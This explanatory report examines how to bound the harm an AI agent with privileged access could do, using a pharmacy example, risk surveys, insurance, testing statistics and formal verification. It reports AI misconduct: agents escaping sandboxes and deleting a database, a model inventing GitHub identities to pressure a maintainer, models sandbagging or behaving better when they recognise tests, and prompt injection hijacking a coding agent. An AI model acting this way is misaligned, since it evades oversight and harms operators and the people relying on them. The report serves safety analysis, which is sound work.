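| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Several countries without power |

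A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any category on this scale. People who tried out the survey thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised that figure to $100 billion and left a gap below it. The same event can also get different ratings in different columns. The 2003 blackout was severe by cost, at most about $10 billion in the United States, but an expert could arguably call it catastrophic because it cut off power to parts of two countries.

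Three of the 24 risks most closely resemble an agent misusing its access. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, deception and copying themselves. They gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misalignment. With "pragmatic" precautions, the figures fell to 12%, 12% and 9%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

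None of these figures is the chance that an agent with privileged access causes a catastrophe, because the weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and the dangerous capabilities category includes misuse as well as malfunction. The categories also overlap, so adding the figures would count some disasters twice. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. At least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely if those 18 risks were independent, but the chance might be only about 22% if a single event would account for all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this combined probability, and they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

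The survey also asked about total harm over five years rather than harm from one failure. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A risk that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by the end of the period, even if no single incident cost more than $1 million. The engineer therefore can't learn from the answers how much harm one agent could do.

Even with ordinary precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, the top of the scale. The format may have contributed to this result, because people who have to spread points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty.

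The experts' reasons are at least as useful as their numbers. On misalignment, one expert predicted that by 2030 AI systems could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and could mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others doubted that current kinds of AI have goals of their own at all. Someone could look for evidence on either point, but neither appears in a record of past losses. The last round ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts couldn't take that into account.

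### What insurers think they can cover

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a stronger reason than a survey participant to get the estimate right, but it also has insurance to sell. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers could profitably cover AI agents if they shared data, set standards and tested their customers' systems. Trout and three of his co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Others work at insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon, or at Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers would benefit if businesses believed that agents were risky enough to insure but safe enough to use, which is roughly what the study concludes. Six people, including Trout, co-wrote both this study and the expert survey, so the two aren't fully independent.

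Trout and his co-authors think the largest possible loss from a single incident is rising. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which the solar company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Families have brought wrongful death cases, which Trout and his colleagues think could settle for millions or tens of millions each. They also point to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system.

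The lawsuits mostly concern what an AI system told people rather than what it did with access to a database. The cyber capabilities are more relevant to the pharmacy, but they show what an agent might do without measuring any actual losses.

Incidents have become rarer relative to use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. At those rates, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 80% over two years. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

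The growing number of incidents makes it harder to tell whether the upper limit on losses has risen. If losses have a heavy tail, four times as many incidents will usually produce a larger record loss, even if agents haven't become more dangerous. The typical record would be about four times as large with an α of 1, and about sixteen times as large with an α of 0.5. The jump from an airline refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than either, but these are selected examples, and the refund may not have been the largest loss of its year. The evidence supports the claim that the largest known losses have grown, but it is weaker evidence that the largest possible loss has grown.

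Trout and colleagues have a stronger argument about losses that happen together. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one company's model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If a single fault causes them all, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $1 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer has to hold far more money in reserve when the losses have a single cause.

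Most developers of AI applications have a second supplier's model ready in case the first one fails. This helps if the first model stops working, but it does little about harm the model has already done before anyone switches, such as deleting a thousand databases.

Insurers currently limit their AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think that a large business could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, and that private insurers could survive a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions. They consider losses above about $50 billion, such as those from AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control, almost uninsurable without government help. That figure is an estimate of how much private insurers can pay, and the harm could be much greater. They suggest an arrangement like the one already used for American nuclear power, in which insurers cover roughly the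 first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

### Where developers and lawmakers draw the line

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Typically, a company promises to add stronger safeguards if a model's test results reach a certain threshold, and some companies promise to pause development if they can't provide those safeguards.

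The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering large AI developers, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population.

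| Who sets the threshold | Term | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Catastrophic | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Identify losses that strain insurers |
| California | Catastrophic | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Define developers' legal duties |
| Trout and colleagues | Societal-scale | Over $50 billion | Identify losses that need government help |
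| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion | Mark the top of a survey scale |
| OpenAI | Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Decide which dangers to track |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic | About 800 million people affected | Classify risks |

The same word can thus mean very different amounts of harm. The thresholds also imply different dollar amounts per death. The survey scale puts a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. California's figures imply about $20 million per death or serious injury, and OpenAI's roughly $100 million. Nobody proposed these as exchange rates, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not be equivalent. But the choice of rate can change whether an event meets a threshold.

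Whether an event exceeds the survey's $100 billion threshold also depends on which losses are counted. Trout and colleagues cite figures that put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $56 billion in lives and property at 2026 prices, but about $150 billion when lost economic output is included.

None of these thresholds limits harm. A law that makes companies report fires costing more than $1 billion doesn't stop a fire from causing more damage than that. Harm below a threshold isn't necessarily acceptable either. If the pharmacy's agent killed 40 patients, the death toll would be below California's threshold. The law's duties also apply to large AI developers, not to pharmacies.

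AI companies could define more clearly how much risk they accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. The researchers scored only published documents, so a company may have a clearer private policy.

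### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some people object that a figure such as 21.5% has no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count how often AI systems have caused catastrophes on this scale. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and found that experts disagreed most about the extremes. An average can hide that disagreement. If three-quarters of a panel said 2% and the rest said 80%, the average would be 21.5%, even though no one on the panel gave an estimate close to that.

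Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk was low, as with the false missile warnings. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe by then were 21.5%, there would still be a 78.5% chance of avoiding one.

The experts' estimates may also be too high. Earlier studies found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for much worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

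The usual reply is that nobody can avoid making some estimate. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Suppose the pharmacy's agent saves $40,000 a year and its worst failure would cost $2 million. If the pharmacy cares only about expected costs and uses the agent, it is acting as though the chance of that failure is below 2% a year, even if it never states a number.

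This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate is good. The pharmacy's choice implies only that the chance is below 2%, and its owner may never have thought about that chance. An expert's guess could be worse than no guess if it made the owner more confident but no better informed.

A rough estimate may still be enough for some decisions. In the engineer's earlier calculation, moving the backup out of the agent's reach cut the maximum loss from $2.02 million to $120,000. If the separate backup costs $2,000 a year, it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above about 0.1% a year. An expert who says 1% and one who says 20% should both recommend it. But they would disagree about an agent that is worth using only if the chance is below 2%, and averaging their answers wouldn't tell the owner which expert was right.

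Judgement has sometimes worked well with very little data. Trout and colleagues report that insurers were pricing the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, when the technology was still new. They attribute this partly to the engineers insurers employed to inspect the plants. This is a single success, chosen with hindsight. Reactors also change slowly enough for last year's inspection to remain useful, whereas an agent's model, tools and permissions may all change before its insurance policy is renewed.

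## Which limits can be demonstrated, and by what evidence

The pharmacy's owner wouldn't have to choose between experts if the engineer could demonstrate a limit on what the agent can do. The engineer could claim six kinds of limit, each needing different evidence.

| Limit | What she would claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | The agent's computer has no link to the prescription system | An inspection of cables, wireless links, shared services and the way files move | A device, service or person that carries the agent's output across unchecked |
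| Narrow permissions enforced outside the model | The credential can change contact details and nothing else | Attempts at every forbidden operation; a proof about the enforcing software | A forbidden operation that succeeds, or another credential within the agent's reach |
| A cap on rate or value | Refunds stop at $1,000 a day | A test in which the payment system refuses the next refund | A way to reset or bypass the count |
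| Reversible actions and separate backups | Staff can restore any deleted record | A full, timed restoration from a copy the agent can't reach | A credential that opens the copy, or damage older than the oldest copy |
| Inability of the model | The model can't find a way out | Failure with the best available tools, and good reason to think it was trying | One success, or signs that it failed on purpose |
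| Timely human response | Staff stop the agent before losses pass a stated amount | Unannounced drills, including at night and on holidays | Harm that is complete before anyone can respond |

Inability is a claim about the model, but the other claims are about the equipment, software and people around it, so the engineer can check most of them without understanding how the model works. If the database allows 12 operations on each of 40 tables, she can try all 480 in an afternoon by using the agent's credential on a copy with the same settings. This test shows what that credential allows, but it doesn't reveal other credentials the agent could find, such as the courier's password, so she also has to search everything the agent can read.

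Physical separation is harder to check than it sounds, because systems can still be connected indirectly. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared a service that did. Separation also only delays the harm if a pharmacist copies the agent's merged records into the prescription system every evening without checking them.

To test the backups, she should restore the whole database instead of relying on the hosting company's description. Railway understated what it could recover for PocketOS, and another company might overstate what it can recover.

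A cap on the rate of harm is more useful in combination with a known response time. If each refund is worth at most *v*, the agent can make *r* refunds an hour, and somebody stops it within *t* hours, then

$$\text{loss} \le v \times r \times t.$$

If refunds are capped at $50 each and 100 an hour, and the agent is stopped within eight hours, the loss is at most $40,000. The payment system can enforce the caps on refund size (*v*) and hourly rate (*r*), but the time to stop the agent (*t*) depends on people. Staff might usually respond within an hour, but *t* has to be their slowest response, perhaps over a holiday weekend. The engineer could instead give the agent a permission that expires every eight hours unless a pharmacist renews it. The limit would then hold even if nobody were watching, but not if the pharmacist renewed the permission out of habit. Limiting the agent's rate and running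 time doesn't help against a single devastating action, such as the deletion that took PocketOS's agent nine seconds.

### What clean test runs can show

When a claim depends on how the agent behaves, the engineer can run the agent many times and count the failures. If it fails on a proportion *p* of tasks, independently of one another, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

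$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After *n* runs without a failure, 3/*n* is called the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce that many clean runs less than 5% of the time. (The chance that the true rate is below this limit also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.) After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03%. If a thousand pharmacies each gave their agent a thousand tasks a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 300 failures a day.

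The limit is on how often the agent fails, not on how much harm a failure does.

Showing that an agent fails less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without a failure. If the agent does 100 tasks a day, showing that it fails less than once in ten years takes about 1.1 million tasks without a failure, or 30 years at the normal pace. When the supplier updates the model, the count starts again unless somebody can show that the earlier results still apply.

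Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

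Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failures of one test program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the program, they derive

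$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

where $t_0$ is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

A tester could start with more confidence, perhaps because the same developers' earlier programs worked well. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even after *n* successful projects without a failure, the chance that the next one succeeds is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. If the tester starts out much more confident than that, very little of the final confidence comes from the test.

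British guidance for nuclear power stations never allowed safety-critical software an assumed failure rate below one in 10,000 occasions when the plant needs it, however good the software seemed, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. The pharmacy could likewise assume that its agent will sometimes fail and make sure that the failure is survivable.

### Checking one program with another

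If separate safety mechanisms are also software, the engineer has to know whether they would fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that do the same job and vote on each result. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, which would be reliable enough for many critical uses.

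But separate programmers often make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to each of 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, more testing can't show that failures are independent, because joint failures might be too rare to appear in a century of testing and still too common to accept in an aircraft. The same problem arises when one language model checks another's work, even if they are different models.

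Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that seldom receive an input and that testers can run very quickly. An agent is unlikely to qualify, since one run may take hours, but the software that checks its permissions might. If each check took a thousandth of a second, the engineer could run three billion in about five weeks. If all of them were correct, she could conclude that the failure rate was below one in a billion for requests like the ones she tested. But an agent looking for a way round the checks wouldn't choose its requests at random. It might work out which request the software handles wrongly and send that one first.

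### When the agent recognises a test

Test results are useful only if the tests resemble real use. Tests of ordinary software can fall short of this by accident, for example when real customers enter longer names than the testers did. A capable agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

Suppose the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean runs then show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. The upper limit for real tasks rises from 300 failures in a million to 3,000. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit. The engineer can't make this correction reliably, because she doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised. Apollo's figures for GPT-6 Astra include only the tests where the model expressed awareness, and it may have recognised more.

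Testing with the agent is a good way to refute a claimed limit, since a single escape from the sandbox shows that escape is possible. An engineer who wants to show that escape is impossible needs other evidence, however many attempts have failed.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program matches a precise specification. Unlike a test, the proof covers every case the specification describes, including those nobody thought to try.

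seL4, the small core of an operating system, controls what the other programs on a computer can access. The seL4 project has proved that seL4 does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that other programs can't change data without permission.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, used seL4 in Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* explains that the helicopter's mission computer had two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the code that communicated with the flight controls, and the other held the camera software. DARPA let a team of professional attackers install their own code in the camera partition. They couldn't break out of that partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter, and they failed again when the helicopter was in flight with two test pilots on board. DARPA (2025)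 says that nobody has hacked the system since.

This is probably the best evidence that engineers can demonstrate a limit on the harm an adversary can do by restricting its access, even when it is already inside the system. The proof didn't depend on the attackers' aims or skill, so it would also apply to an AI agent running in the camera partition. The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the proof, since a better team might have succeeded, but they are a useful check that the proof describes the real helicopter.

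That correspondence is where a proof is most likely to fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that some low-level code is correct (about 340 lines in the version for one common type of processor). An agent that found a way to exploit the hardware might escape without contradicting the proof.

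The seL4 project warns that a proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, which may not be what they meant. If the pharmacy's agent has permission to edit the dosage field, it can enter a fatal dose without violating the rule that only authorised programs may change data. DARPA's programme also produced a drone autopilot that accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this guarantee covered only malformed messages. It did not protect against a harmful command in the correct format from an authenticated sender.

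Verification also takes a lot of work. DARPA's researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a small hobby drone that they secured before the helicopter. The pharmacy couldn't afford that, but it could run its agent on top of a verified system that somebody else built.

### Why the containment theorem doesn't rule this out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can guarantee the containment of an AI far more intelligent than any human. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

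No checker can always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, so a checker that always worked could determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion applies only to a checker that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, notes that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, an engineer needs to prove something about only one particular system.

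Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it would be useless for a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction seems realistic for an agent that merges records, but much less so for a coding agent, which writes and runs new programs.

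The pharmacy can use even a coding agent without solving this problem, because it doesn't need a perfect checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control that blocks harmful actions and allows all others. No control can get every case right, but one that blocks everything it can't show to be safe will err only by blocking harmless actions. Software that refuses every request except changes to a contact field will block many harmless requests, but it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. The theorem's proof relies on a limit of this kind, since it assumes that *T* can't harm anyone while it runs in isolation.

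*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction about the model itself: no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard, but engineers could construct models from operations they have already proved acceptable. It is unclear whether anyone could build a useful language model that way. The paper also calls for a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps, which the pharmacy can approximate by having another program stop the agent after an hour.

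CSER concedes that real AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice. If the theorem does not apply to a system, a proof is possible in principle, but someone still has to produce it.

### DeepMind's claim that a model couldn't do severe harm

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

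DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case didn't define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide what qualifies. The six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months examining the case, had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

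They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and safeguards. DeepMind said the claim applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. A model that drafts research notes can affect far fewer systems than one that edits software updates for every Android phone. Without a definition of severe harm or a description of the model's access, nobody could assess whether the claim established a limit on harm.

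The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The claim also had no clear expiry date, even though DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve some of the skills that would invalidate it.

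DeepMind's argument also depended on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offer Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counter-examples, because in each case one faulty change got past ordinary controls without stealth. Knight's loss of more than $460 million is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example. It still seems relevant, although the update was an accident and DeepMind could reply that it was considering deliberate sabotage. If a harmful change can pass ordinary checks when nobody is trying to hide it, it is hard to see why a deliberate one would need extraordinary stealth.

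Barrett and colleagues judged the case as though DeepMind had relied on it to approve the model, but acknowledge that it may have been only a research exercise. They praise DeepMind for publishing it, call it unusually explicit, and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. That makes the result more worrying, because other companies' claims of inability may be no easier to check.

### Limits outside the model, or no agent at all

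Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, thinks companies should stop relying on an agent's good behaviour. He writes in a GeekWire essay that an agent that behaves correctly 99.9% of the time would still commit thousands of violations a day if it performed millions of daily tasks. He wants software outside the model to restrict what the agent can access, and compares this to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power whatever caused the surge.

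Etzioni's best example is Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the network allowed it. A limit outside the model would have removed the connection regardless of what Claude believed.

Etzioni is also sceptical of relying on people to intervene. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, but AISI said the attempt failed narrowly and that stopping it depended on one person's vigilance. Etzioni answers the objection that agents act too fast for people by pointing out that stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

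A cap has to apply to whatever does the harm, and somebody has to identify that correctly beforehand. An ordinary household circuit breaker, for example, trips at 15 amps or more and mainly protects the wiring from overheating, but about a tenth of an amp through the heart can kill a person. Similarly, the pharmacy's daily refund limit would not protect against one wrong dose.

The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, doubts that such limits will be enough in the most sensitive settings. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that an attacker could take over a coding agent by hiding instructions in the material it was asked to examine. They argue that current models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and that limiting an agent's autonomy is unlikely to solve the problem completely. The institute therefore advises against using agents in cyber defence,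 national security or critical infrastructure. It also considers human oversight inadequate, because people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

Etzioni and the institute agree that nobody should rely on the model to restrict its own actions. Some limits outside the model can still work despite the institute's evidence, because an agent with no route to a power station can't damage it, even if an attacker takes over the agent. But Etzioni doesn't show that organisations can find and close every route, and OpenAI's agents twice got through its sandbox, which was the kind of limit he recommends.

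Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an agent with tight enough limits is still useful. The institute's warning covers agents that read untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code, reach security-critical systems or influence safety-critical decisions. Strict enough limits would remove those powers, but they are often the reason for using an agent in critical infrastructure. Limits can also make it harder to learn what an agent can do. AISI gave its agents internet access to measure this, and now says that such access needs a justification.

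The pharmacy has more choice. Its agent reads names and addresses that customers type in, so the data is untrusted, and a bad merge could change which prescription a pharmacist sees. The pharmacy shouldn't use the agent for that job if it follows the institute's advice. An agent that cleaned up a separate mailing list for the pharmacy's newsletter, with no way to run code or reach other systems, would probably satisfy both Etzioni and the institute. Cleaning up delivery addresses would be a harder case, because a mistake could send one patient's medicine to another.
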